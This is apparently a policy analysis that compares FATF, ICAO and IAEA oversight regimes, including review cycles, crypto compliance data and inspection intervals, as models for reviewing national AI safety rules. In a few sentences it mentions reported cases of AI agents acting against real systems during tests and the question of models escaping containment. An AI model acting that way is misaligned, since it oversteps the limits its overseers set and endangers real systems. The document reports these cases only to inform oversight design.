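Getting a new rating under the clause also takes months. On FATF's ordinary timetable for new ratings, a country submits its material at least six months before the plenary. Suppose an AI safety body had the same rules, and Arvenia repealed its AI safety law in April 2029, about a year after its report came out. Members could order a new rating in June 2029 and approve it in February 2030. By then, the published rating would have been wrong for nearly a year. If the body waited for the ordinary follow-up report in early 2031, the rating would have been wrong for almost two years.

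Nominating a country for the faster track can be quicker. Any member of FATF or of a regional body can nominate a country that has seriously weakened its laws or substantially backtracked since its report. The nomination is due only a month before the review group's next meeting. If the plenary accepts it, the country goes straight into active review, without the usual year to act. But this is a more serious step, because it can put the country on the grey list.

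### The United States, 2016 to 2026

FATF published its previous evaluation of the United States, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, on 1 December 2016. It described a robust system with one serious weakness. The authorities could not get timely information about companies' beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them.

From 1 January 2024, a scheme meant to close this gap required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. That year, FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, from non-compliant to largely compliant in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

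The new rating soon became inaccurate. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from the scheme through an interim rule. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the new evaluation at length, reports that FinCEN had already received about 15 million reports from these companies. The original scheme would have covered 32 million companies. FATF's assessors put the number covered by the narrower scheme at 11,667 foreign companies a year.

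The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March 2026. The plenary adopted their report in October and FATF published it on 1 December, exactly ten years after the previous one. The United States is now rated partially compliant on Recommendation 24. For about 20 months, FATF's latest published rating had credited the country with a duty that no longer applied to domestic companies.

The diminished-compliance clause would probably not have corrected this much sooner. In 2025 the United States was still under the follow-up rules of the previous round. Even under the new rules, Recommendation 24 is not one of the six for which the plenary can order a new rating. The clause would only have let members ask the United States to address the problem in its follow-up. To move the country to the faster track instead, members would have had to nominate it and convince the plenary that the exemption seriously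 weakened its legal framework.

The law changed again after the visit. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN issued a final rule that made the exemption permanent and provided for deleting the data it held on US persons. FATF's assessors recorded this in a footnote. The delay did little harm to the ratings, because the exemption was already in force during the visit and the assessors had taken it into account.

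The deletion is a bigger problem because it is hard to reverse. FinCEN asked the US National Archives for permission to dispose of the exempted companies' reports, and public comment closed on 30 November, the day before FATF published its evaluation. Pycraft points out that the list of key actions does not address disposal. The United States will next report to FATF in about three years, and FinCEN may have deleted the records long before then.

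The gap between adoption and publication also let the government describe the results first. On 6 November the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the US system. The claim had some basis, since the US scored well on nine of the eleven effectiveness outcomes. But it had low ratings on the other two, and the public could not read the report for another 25 days. The trade press then described the results very differently, as in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026).

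Those two low ratings put the United States in enhanced follow-up. It is nowhere near the faster track.

### The same dates in an AI safety review

Suppose that an AI safety body had reviewed the United States on exactly these dates. It would have fixed its standard on 1 July 2025, finished its visit on 27 March 2026 and published on 1 December 2026. California's SB 53, already in force, would have counted. The ratings would have missed the following:

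- **The June executive order** came more than two months after the visit.
- **The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models** would have come while the reviewers were revising their first draft, and the models would have been back before they finished the second.
- **The July disclosures about AI agents** that had acted against real systems during tests would have been some of the best evidence on whether containment rules work. They came about four months too late.
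- **Most of the year's progress in capabilities** came after the visit, including almost the entire rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.
- **The New York and Illinois laws** were not yet in force. The reviewers could have described them but could not have raised a rating because of them.

The reviewers could have warned readers about most of this in footnotes, as FATF did with the August rule, but footnotes would not have changed a rating or added to the list of actions. The follow-up report would be due in late 2029, and the next full review in about 2032 if the body kept to a six-year cycle.

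The standard would also have been a difficulty, because reviewers can rate a country only on the questions in the standard. A text from July 2025 might well have included a question about whether developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. It is less likely to have included one about how regulators make sure that a model cannot escape the test, which became a public issue a year later.

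A diminished-compliance clause would help with only some of these gaps. If California repealed SB 53, that would closely match FATF's own examples. A new AI capability would not, because it would increase the danger without changing the country's laws. The closest FATF procedure also lets members nominate a country for the faster track if it appears to pose substantial risks. FATF intended this for countries likely to qualify on their ratings anyway, but an AI body could write a broader version that covered new capabilities.

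## Yearly crypto reviews between Task Force rounds

FATF has already had to update its rules for a new technology partway through a round of country evaluations. In October 2018 it extended Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to crypto assets such as Bitcoin and to the firms that trade, transfer or hold them for customers. It added detailed rules in June 2019. By then it had evaluated the United States and other countries against the old text, and the next full US evaluation was still years away.

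Waiting for the next round was risky because crypto firms can easily move abroad. Forkast quotes FATF's warning that a country that took no action could become a "safe haven" for unregulated firms. FATF therefore began to check this one Recommendation separately. It published the first review in 2020 and one every year since, seven in all. These are targeted reviews, which take place outside the round and cover one subject or a chosen group of countries.

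### What goes into a yearly review

The seventh review, by FATF (2026), relies heavily on a survey. Between February and June 2026, FATF asked the 205 countries and territories in its global network what they had done about crypto, and 147 answered. Nobody independently checked their answers. FATF reasonably assumed that the 58 that didn't answer had made no progress, but most of the percentages in the review count only those that answered, so they probably make the world look more compliant than it is.

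The review also includes every published rating on Recommendation 15, whether from a full evaluation or a follow-up report. There were 149 by April 2026. These ratings come from outside experts, which makes them more reliable than the survey, but each is only as recent as its report and covers only technical compliance.

Since March 2024, FATF has also published a table of individual countries. It covers all FATF members, plus any other country that has more than 0.25% of global crypto trading or is among the top 30 for crypto ownership and use. FATF started with 20 non-members, added nine in 2025 and found two more in 2026. The table now lists just under 70 countries, which together account for about 97% of the world market. It records whether each country says it has taken certain steps, such as passing a licensing law, inspecting crypto firms or penalising one. The last column gives the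 country's latest rating and its year.

Choosing the countries takes data that governments may not have. FATF credited four blockchain-analysis companies, including Chainalysis and TRM Labs, with helping in 2025. In 2026 it had to change how it measured the number of users because the figures it had relied on were no longer free. A body listing the countries that matter most for frontier AI might have similar trouble getting figures on computing power or model use from private companies.

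FATF stresses that being listed in the table does not indicate a country's risk or compliance. But it suggests that governments may treat every crypto firm from a country without effective licensing as higher-risk. Firms from a country whose row is full of "no" answers could therefore lose some business, which is almost the only penalty the yearly review carries.

The yearly survey keeps the published information recent. FATF published the seventh review on 16 July 2026, about three months after the April cut-off for ratings and within weeks of the last survey answers. With a three-month delay and a yearly cycle, the latest published answers are nine months old on average and never more than 15 months old. Findings from the six-year round are, on average, almost three years older than those answers.

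The ratings column is much more out of date. At least eight countries in the July 2026 table, including China and the United States, had expert ratings from 2020, though the US answers in the same table were from spring 2026. Greece, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Spain, all FATF members, had no rating on the revised text seven years after FATF completed it.

### The ratings from 2022 to 2026

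FATF has analysed the ratings on Recommendation 15 every year since 2022:

| Year | Assessed | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | Largely compliant or better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 54 | 1 | 12 | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| 2023 | 98 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 | 26% |
| 2024 | 130 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 | 25% |
| 2025 | 138 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 | 30% |
| 2026 | 149 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 | 35% |

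The Bahamas is the only country rated compliant, and its rating dates from 2022. Another 56 countries had no rating by April 2026. Counting those, only about a quarter of the network is rated largely compliant or better.

The share in the last column rose by 11 percentage points in four years, nearly all of it after 2024. But most of the countries in the 2026 row are missing from the 2022 row, because assessors had not reached them yet. A change in the share can therefore come from countries improving their laws or from a different mix of countries.

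Even the change over a single year is hard to interpret. Between 2025 and 2026, 11 more countries received a rating, and the number of largely compliant ratings also rose by 11. The totals would be the same if assessors had rated every newcomer largely compliant while four previously rated countries slipped from partially compliant to non-compliant, or if every newcomer had been non-compliant while 11 previously rated countries moved up to largely compliant. The truth is probably between these two cases. A better measure would be how many of the 54 countries in the 2022 row have improved since.

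FATF describes the progress as modest. In 2023 it called global implementation "relatively poor", according to its *Virtual Assets* page, and three years later almost two-thirds of rated countries were still partially compliant or worse.

### More laws than enforcement

Countries have made the most visible progress on the Travel Rule, which requires a crypto firm sending a payment to collect details of the sender and the recipient and pass them to the receiving firm, much as banks do with wire transfers. If a customer of an exchange in Singapore sends crypto to a customer of an exchange in Kenya, the first exchange has to tell the second who both people are. The rule works only if both countries impose it and both exchanges comply.

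In FATF's surveys, the number of countries with a Travel Rule law rose from 35 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, 85 in 2025 and 91 in 2026, which is fast for legislation. In its press release, FATF (2026) highlighted that the share had risen from 73% to 83% in the last year. That overstates the gain, because only six more countries reported a law and the share rose partly because the number of countries counted fell from 117 to 109. The 91 countries are 44% of the whole network.

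Far fewer countries have enforced their laws. Of the 91 countries, 55 had not issued any finding, penalty or other supervisory measure about the Travel Rule. (The review's summary puts this at "almost half", but 55 of 91 is 60%.) FATF thinks this is probably because many of the laws are new. That can't be the whole explanation, since 65 countries already reported a law in 2024 and only 36 had taken any action by 2026.

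Changes in the number of replies distort other trends too. The share of countries that had assessed their crypto risks rose from 76% to 86% between 2025 and 2026, but the number that had done so was 124 in both years. The share that had licensed at least one crypto firm fell from 65% to 58%, though the number of countries stayed at 76. A few countries gave answers that made little sense, saying they had inspected a crypto firm but had never licensed or registered one.

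Countries do worse when outside experts rate them than when they report on themselves. Only 48 of the 149 countries rated so far meet or mostly meet the requirement to assess crypto risks and act on the results, although 124 told FATF that they had done an assessment. The requirement goes further than the survey question, which explains part of the difference. An early survey showed a similar gap. PAM Insight's *Majority of jurisdictions still yet to implement FATF standards on virtual assets* reports that in FATF's second review, in 2021, 58 of 128 countries said they had put the rules in place. In the 2022 figures, only 13 of the 54 countries with a rating were largely compliant or better.

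Sometimes the two kinds of evidence conflict. Belgium reported in 2026 that it had a licensing law and a Travel Rule law, and that it had inspected crypto firms or planned to. Experts had rated it non-compliant the year before. Belgium may have fixed its rules since, or its answers may be too generous, and a foreign regulator can't tell which from the table.

The difference between law and practice is widest in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where people trade or lend through software on a blockchain without a company in the middle. FATF's rules apply if somebody controls the arrangement or has enough influence over it, even if that person is hard to find, but not if there really is nobody in charge. Of 142 countries that answered, 44 said their measures covered DeFi. Four required a licence or registration, two had granted one, and one had taken enforcement action. These numbers are low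 mostly because 132 of the 142 had not identified any DeFi arrangement on their territory that fell under the rules.

An AI review would probably find something similar with open-weight models. A country could pass a law covering anyone who modifies and re-releases a powerful model, and truthfully report that law in a survey. But its regulator might never find any of these people, since they can do the work on rented hardware without telling anyone.

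### The targeted review of 2026

At its plenary of 28 to 30 October 2026, FATF decided to run a targeted review of individual countries with significant crypto activity, according to a news report from Taiwan, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). FATF will choose the countries by objective criteria, but it has published neither the criteria nor a list. It plans to release the first results in June 2027 and a second set in October 2027. The countries will then face faster follow-up than usual, and FATF will continue to offer training.

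This is quick by FATF's standards, with the first results due about eight months after the decision. The faster follow-up may matter even more, because the usual wait is three years. FATF is also concentrating on the places where a failure would do the most damage, which a yearly survey of 205 countries cannot do.

Unlike an ordinary round, the review singles countries out, and the objective criteria are probably meant to make that acceptable. They will be more convincing if FATF publishes them before the results, so that no government suspects it of choosing the countries first and the criteria afterwards.

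How much the review adds to the yearly survey will depend on how it collects evidence. If experts read case files and speak to crypto firms, FATF could learn in 2027 whether a Travel Rule law has changed anything. If countries only fill in a longer questionnaire, most of the problems with self-reporting will remain.

The decision also came late. FATF extended Recommendation 15 in October 2018, and it took eight years to go from the new rule to a closer look at the countries that matter most, even though several of the yearly reviews had already reported weak implementation. According to 品傳媒, the compliance company ComplyAdvantage sees the review as a response to a declaration that FATF's ministers made in April 2026, which would mean that political backing determined the timing.

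### Why compliance rose slowly

Lack of capacity explains part of the slow progress. A count of FATF's table shows that about 70% of rated FATF members are largely compliant, compared with about a quarter of other rated countries. FATF also reports that countries with less capacity are struggling. But its members also differ from other countries because they wrote the rules and have to face each other at every plenary. Money and staff are not enough on their own either, since Australia, Denmark and Finland are only partially compliant and Belgium is non-compliant.

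Some rules are also harder to meet than others, and the ratings reflect this. Of the 149 countries, 87 meet or mostly meet the requirement to co-operate with foreign authorities on crypto cases. Many could probably do this with powers they already had. Only 43 meet or mostly meet the requirement on preventive measures for crypto firms, which includes the Travel Rule. The same countries faced the same reviews on both requirements, so the reviews cannot explain the difference. For DeFi, even a rich and willing government may not know whom to regulate.

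The yearly review puts little pressure on countries. It does not change a country's rating, and if a country ignores the survey, FATF assumes the worst but does nothing more. More pressure would probably help, but FATF's experience with its grey list suggests limits. Vietnam, which is on the list, was due to finish its ten action items by May 2025. 品傳媒 reports that by October 2026 it was still so far behind that FATF threatened further steps. FATF's table also lists Vietnam as undecided on whether to permit or ban crypto firms. FATF checks the countries on the list often, so a lack of reviews is unlikely to explain Vietnam's delays.

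Ignorance was not the main obstacle in Cambodia either, a country with one of the worst crypto problems. FATF had an accurate rating from the start, because experts found the country non-compliant in 2021. According to FATF, a financial conglomerate based there laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. When another company froze more than $29 million that the conglomerate held in a stablecoin, a crypto token tied to the dollar, the conglomerate launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. A newer rating would not have stopped the laundering or the launch of the new stablecoin.

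The yearly reviews did help FATF notice such tricks. In 2026 it published separate reports on stablecoins, offshore crypto firms and DeFi, and the seventh review describes how criminals use AI to find flaws in crypto software. A full evaluation from 2020 could not have covered most of this. The best reason for an AI safety body to copy the yearly review may be that it gives reviewers a regular occasion to ask whether the rules still address the right dangers, even if countries are slow to follow them.

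It is hard to say whether compliance would have been worse without the reviews, because FATF covered the whole network, leaving no comparison group. Travel Rule laws spread quickly in the years when FATF was asking about them and, from 2024, publishing the answers country by country. But the European Union also applied its own Travel Rule to all 27 members from the end of 2024, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Governments also had a reason to wait, since a country that regulated early risked losing crypto firms to one that didn't. A public table makes it harder to benefit from waiting. The reviews probably sped up the passing of laws somewhat and had much less effect on enforcement, on which the survey has only a few yes-or-no questions.

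## Aviation safety: continuous monitoring instead of an audit cycle

FATF kept its round of evaluations and added a yearly check on one subject. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made a bigger change. In January 2013 it replaced its six-year audit cycle and began choosing which countries to review based on risk, using data that governments and others send in continuously.

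Through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), ICAO checks whether each government can supervise airlines and airports, for instance whether its inspectors have the right training and follow up on the faults they find. ICAO does not audit the airlines or airports themselves. Many of the auditors are experts on loan from national authorities, so the audits are close to peer review.

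### Why ICAO gave up the cycle

ICAO began voluntary safety assessments in 1996 and sent the full report only to the country concerned. Audits became mandatory in 1999. From 2005 they covered all of ICAO's safety-related standards, and every member was due for one within six years.

By the time its assembly met in 2007, ICAO had audited almost half of its members. According to ICAO Journal's *The USOAP Evolved* (2010), delegates were very pleased with the audits but thought six years was too long and wanted ICAO to look at countries more often. The article describes the old audit as a one-time "snap-shot".

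The cycle also treated all countries alike. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) reports that each audit used the same 900 or so questions, although some countries needed little attention and others needed a lot of help. Countries with low audit scores, many accidents and fast-growing air traffic alarmed ICAO most. Henry Gourdji, who ran the audit section, said "our hands were tied" because ICAO could not go back for six years, even if it had the staff.

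A shorter cycle would have kept the findings more current, but it would have cost more and still spread auditors evenly across countries. In 2008 ICAO set up a study group, which compared six options and preferred continuous monitoring as the most efficient and sustainable. Some governments thought a two-year transition was too rushed and would overwhelm smaller countries, and a few suggested as long as six years, but ICAO kept it at two.

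### The data that governments send in

Each country has access to an online platform, where ICAO expects it to keep four things up to date:

- a questionnaire about its aviation activity
- a list of the differences between its own rules and ICAO's standards
- a self-assessment against the audit questions
- its progress in correcting the problems that ICAO has found

ICAO does not verify this data when it receives it. According to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), ICAO uses the data to decide which countries to visit, what to examine and how to prepare, but the data cannot change a country's score. Other governments can see the data only if the country agrees.

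FATF's crypto survey does almost the opposite, since FATF publishes answers that nobody has checked. Under ICAO's system, a flattering answer earns no public credit, though a government might still give one to put off a visit. But governments also have less reason to keep the data current. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2022 to 2024, only 43% of countries had used the online tool for reporting differences, though some of the others may have reported on paper.

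ICAO can also send a country a mandatory information request. If the country doesn't reply fully and on time, ICAO can record a finding against it without a visit. ICAO used this power on just four countries in those three years.

### Choosing whom to visit, and how

ICAO combines the data into a risk profile for each country. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) lists the original indicators, which include earlier audit results, the number of flights and accidents, expected traffic growth, and progress on correcting known problems. More recently, ICAO has worked on adding outside data that a government cannot improve by reporting more favorably on itself, such as the results of American and European ground inspections of foreign aircraft.

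Each June ICAO publishes a provisional list of the next year's visits, and it updates the list in January. It has several kinds of check to choose from:

| Type of check | What happens | Number, 2022–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full audit | A team visits for about two weeks | 36 |
| Focused audit | A team visits for about a week and covers priority questions | 6 |
| Validation mission | A team visits for about a week to see whether the country has fixed known problems | 15 |
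| Off-site validation | Experts check the country's evidence without travelling | 16 |
| Mandatory information request | The country has to send information or documents | 4 |

These add up to 77. ICAO (2025) reports 97 activities for the period, but that total includes 14 workshops and six assessments of national safety programmes, which took place in the same countries and years as the six focused audits.

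The choice depends on how much progress the country has made, its risk profile and whether its aviation system has changed significantly. FATF does not consider whether a country's system has changed when it sets the order of countries in its round. ICAO mostly limits off-site checks to laws, regulations and procedures.

ICAO can follow up quickly. It audited Armenia from 24 January to 5 February 2024 and had a team back in the country on 12 August, whereas FATF usually waits three years.

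### The score

The auditors mark each question as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The 2020 edition, which they used from 2022 to 2024, had 790 questions. A country's score for "effective implementation" is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 700 questions apply to Arvenia and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 70%. If it then corrects seven problems and ICAO confirms this, the score rises to 71% without a new audit.

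The formula gives every question the same weight, so an incomplete procedure can lower a country's score as much as a failure to inspect its airlines. ICAO partly makes up for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

The questions cover eight parts of an oversight system. Five concern what a country has set up, such as laws, a regulator and trained staff, which is close to what FATF calls technical compliance. The other three concern whether the country issues licences properly, monitors licence holders and gets safety problems fixed, which is nearer to effectiveness.

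### Significant safety concerns

Some problems are too dangerous to leave to a corrective plan. ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" when a government lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Auditors can identify such a concern during an audit, a validation mission or an information request.

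ICAO sets out the steps in its training slides:

1. The team leader passes the evidence to an ICAO committee, which has 15 days to confirm or dismiss the concern.
2. If the committee confirms it, the country has 15 days to respond with evidence of what it has done.
3. If the response solves the problem, ICAO closes the case. If not, it publishes the concern on the platform that all member governments can use.
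4. If the concern is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO puts it on its public website.

Other governments can therefore learn of a serious failure within weeks of its discovery. FATF's clause on diminished compliance is slower because action under it has to wait for a plenary. ICAO gives the technical details to other governments, which can restrict the country's airlines, but it does not itself punish the country.

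Thailand went through the whole process between 2015 and 2017. ICAO audited it in January 2015. According to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, the country reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria, with problems in areas including personnel licensing and training. Thailand's response did not satisfy ICAO, which made its significant safety concern (SSC) public on 18 June. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator that October and made its airlines reapply for their operating certificates. In December the United States lowered its own safety rating for Thailand, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes there. ICAO lifted the concern on 6 October 2017.

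The public heard of the problem after about five months, and Thailand took more than two years to solve it. More recent cases have also been slow. ICAO found 11 significant safety concerns from 2022 to 2024, and eight of them were still open at the end of 2024, along with one from 2018. These nine concerned six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

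### Fewer full audits than before

Continuous monitoring was supposed to give ICAO more recent information, but full audits have become rarer. To audit all its members in six years, ICAO needed about 32 audits a year. From 2022 to 2024 it averaged 12. Auditing all 193 members would take 16 years at that rate, or about 13 years at the 2024 rate of 15 audits.

For example, Poland's Civil Aviation Authority says that ICAO usually audits it every ten years. The 2008 audit covered all subjects, but the 2018 audit covered only accident investigation and aerodromes. The next is due in 2028. By then, ICAO's findings on the other subjects will be 20 years old, unless it has checked them in some other way.

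ICAO had audited 187 countries by the end of 2024, but only 159 had received any monitoring activity since the change of method. That suggests that 28 countries had gone about a decade without even an off-site validation. Many of them may be low-risk, and the system is meant to check such countries less often. But the risk profile of a country that nobody has visited for ten years depends heavily on old results and unverified data.

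Limited money and staff are part of the explanation. ICAO's budget does not grow in nominal terms, experienced staff are retiring, and the programme relies on experts on loan from governments. It had 114 qualified auditors at the end of 2024, of whom 34 were 60 or older.

Governments also put off audits. ICAO postponed ten safety activities at countries' request from 2022 to 2024, and such requests often come too late for it to prepare another country instead. In its separate programme for aviation security, countries asked to postpone about 30% of audits. ICAO now wants 120 days' notice and may ask a country that gives less to cover the wasted costs. If a country keeps refusing, ICAO can send a mandatory information request and eventually raise a significant safety concern.

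### What the scores show

The average score of the 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. (ICAO's paper for its 2025 assembly gives 67.7% for the same date, perhaps because it covers more countries.) Countries improved most at setting up their systems. The five parts of the score that measure this rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the three that measure what regulators do in practice. The score for getting safety problems fixed rose by only two points, to 57%. FATF similarly found that crypto laws spread faster than enforcement.

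Scores for individual countries changed a lot, which the average doesn't show. ICAO compared successive audits of the same country in 89 cases over the ten years. Scores rose in 50 of them, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by an average of 15 points. On average, a new audit changed a country's score by about 18 points up or down, so an old score is a poor guide to a country's present state.

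ICAO's most recent figures don't support its conclusion that countries tend to do better with every new audit. From 2022 to 2024, 25 audits raised the country's score by an average of 11 points and 17 audits lowered it by an average of 17 points, so the overall change was close to zero. The global average can still rise because validation missions and off-site checks look at whether countries have fixed known problems, so they probably raise scores much more often than they lower them. An unreported decline may not show up until the next full audit.

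It is also hard to tell how much the programme has improved safety because, as with FATF's crypto reviews, there is no comparison group. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though traffic has grown, but ICAO gives its audits only part of the credit, alongside technology and other safety measures.

Outside experts have mostly criticised the questions and the workload. ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts* called for more focused questions and less administrative work for governments and ICAO. A later advisory group made 42 recommendations, many of them about avoiding duplication with other audits. ICAO had closed 27 of the 42 by the end of 2024.

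### Changes in 2025 and 2026

ICAO has been rewriting its audit questions to test how well countries manage risk as well as whether they follow set rules. The new edition adds a separate audit area for state safety programmes, the national plans for finding and reducing aviation risks. ICAO published it in late 2024 for use in audits from July 2025, giving governments more than eight months to prepare. ICAO planned to try the new method in 2025 and use it fully in 2026.

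Before this, ICAO assessed state safety programmes separately, and the results did not count towards a country's score. It did only six of these assessments in 2022 and 2023, then suspended them so that it could merge them with ordinary audits. So even with continuous monitoring, it takes years to add a new subject to the audits and longer to test every country on it.

For 2026 to 2028, ICAO also planned a new version of its online platform, more data from partners and a 15% increase in staff costs for the programme. The increase would help, but not enough to return to 32 audits a year.

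### What carries over to AI

ICAO can ask 790 questions because governments have agreed detailed standards on subjects ranging from pilot licences to runway safety areas. AI safety has no comparable standards, but an AI body could still start with a few dozen questions about a regulator's powers, staff and procedures, which need less technical agreement than questions about how to test a model.

The lack of accident data for AI is a bigger gap. Donoghue reports that ICAO's staff compared audit results with safety records and found that low scores went with more accidents, which was good reason to think the audits measured something real. Nobody could do this for AI yet. California's duty to report serious incidents is less than a year old, and much of what the public knows about AI agents acting against real systems comes from the developers' own disclosures. Aviation has decades of records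 on fatal accidents, which are hard to hide, although 55% of countries still have no accident and incident database that allows proper analysis.

Aviation regulators are also much better established than AI evaluators, although 45% of countries do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff. Most of the evaluators that Schwab and colleagues mapped lack a regulator's powers, and in many countries it would be unclear who should fill in the questionnaire.

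The significant safety concern is probably the part of ICAO's system that would be most useful for AI, because it has short deadlines and ICAO can raise one without waiting for a scheduled audit. But it applies only when a country has failed to enforce an agreed minimum, so an AI body would have to widen the definition to cover new capabilities. FATF's clause on diminished compliance has the same gap.

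It would also need to hear about problems quickly. Suppose Arvenia repeals its AI safety law a month after an audit. Under ICAO's method, reviewers could learn of this from the press, send an information request and record a finding without travelling. They would find it much harder to discover that Arvenia's regulator had stopped reading incident reports, and might not find out until they visited.

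ICAO's auditors already ask whether a country has a working procedure, with realistic deadlines for each step, for amending its laws and regulations when international standards change. About a third of countries fall short, partly because they have too few qualified people to write the rules. An AI body could ask the same question from the start.

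## Nuclear safety: inspections timed to the hazard and reviews set off by an accident

ICAO visits risky countries more often than safe ones, but it has no way to calculate how often it needs to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the UN system, tries to calculate this for material that a government could secretly use to build a bomb. It estimates how long the government would need to turn the material into a bomb and aims to detect the attempt before the government could finish.

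In these inspections, the agency's staff visit nuclear sites, measure the material, check seals and compare the results with the operator's records. They do not rate a country's laws. Peer review is used for a separate subject, the safety of nuclear power plants, where governments review one another about every three years and sometimes after an accident.

### How the IAEA set its intervals

Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's estimates are for the worst case, in which the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly.

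From these estimates the agency derived its detection goals, the longest time that should pass between the removal of material and its discovery. The IAEA's 2001 glossary of safeguards terms gives both:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or unused fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
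| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one weapon. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

The two columns match only loosely in the top row. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have its weapon parts about three weeks before the IAEA was due to detect the loss. More frequent inspections would have closed that gap but would probably have been expensive. Inspectors can also miss a loss. In 2001 the agency planned its sampling to give a 90% chance of detecting a loss where it wanted a high probability, and a 20% chance where it accepted a low one.

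By the same reasoning, any review's cycle length plus its reporting delay should be shorter than the time a country would need to do serious harm after breaking the rules. If that time is three months, monthly inspections with results two weeks later are fast enough, but yearly inspections are too slow, however thorough.

### From fixed intervals to a plan for each state

The fixed goals covered only the material that states had declared. In the 1990s the IAEA had to rethink its methods because some states under full inspection agreements turned out to have nuclear material and activities at sites they had not declared. Monthly visits to the declared sites would not have revealed them.

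In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an additional agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access. If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of hidden material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. A hidden conversion plant is unlikely in such a state, so the agency can accept longer detection times and do less at some declared sites.

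Since the early 2000s the IAEA has gone further by writing separate approaches for many individual states. Its analysts map the plausible steps by which a state could obtain weapon material. They also consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry and how well the state co-operates, and then decide how often and how closely to check each step. The agency sets out these checks in a yearly plan, which it can change during the year. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, counts 132 states with such an approach, 67 of which have the broader conclusion.

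The three fixed goals have therefore lost much of their importance. The chapter on safeguards concepts in the IAEA's 2022 glossary doesn't list them and defines detection time more flexibly, as the time available to notice a step towards a weapon. But the agency still uses conversion times in its older inspection criteria and relies mainly on those criteria for states without an individual approach.

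A state can also lose its good standing. The IAEA (2020) reported that it could not draw the broader conclusion for 2019 for one state that had previously received it. FATF also checks well-rated countries less closely, but it normally waits three years before checking them again.

This takes far more work than a peer review. In 2023 the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while FATF's six to nine evaluations a year need fewer than 900 person-days of visits.

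### An AI equivalent of conversion time

For a large data centre, the nearest equivalent is the time its owner would need to train a dangerous model there. If the owner has the data and the software ready, as the IAEA's worst-case assumptions would suggest, this is a simple division:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A data centre with 1,000 chips, the size at which Trager and colleagues suggested licensing, would take 29 days to train a model with 10^24 operations and almost eight years to train one at California's threshold of 10^26. A data centre with 100,000 chips could train the larger model in 29 days. An inspectorate could therefore visit the largest sites every month and small ones much less often.

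The calculation depends on how many operations a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics of a bomb is well understood. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and they can make it more capable later without retraining it from scratch.

Any AI figure would also need constant revision. The IAEA's conversion times were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because plutonium does not get easier to work with from year to year. But Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability was falling tenfold every two years. If it still is, training that takes 29 days now would take about three days in two years, even on the same chips.

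Once a dangerous model exists, the warning time may almost disappear. Its developer could publish the weights on the day a law lapsed, or a thief could copy them in hours. Because copying leaves the original file in place, the theft would not show up in an inventory as a missing kilogram of plutonium would. For models that stay secure, a more useful measure of warning time is the lag before an open-weight model catches up, which most estimates put at three to seven months.

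Parts of an AI conversion time can be measured, and rough figures would be enough to plan inspections of data centres. A country review every six years, or even every year, would give little warning because it would miss a dangerous training run that took a month. Reviewers could still check whether the country had its own inspectors who would notice such a run.

### Three-yearly reviews of nuclear safety

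Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, describes it as an "incentive convention", which commits countries to general principles and does not interfere directly with national regulators. One of these principles is that a country must have a regulator that is not also in charge of promoting nuclear energy.

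Each member must report on its own compliance every three years, according to Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026). The other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a two-week meeting in Vienna. Unlike FATF's assessors, they do not visit the country as part of this process.

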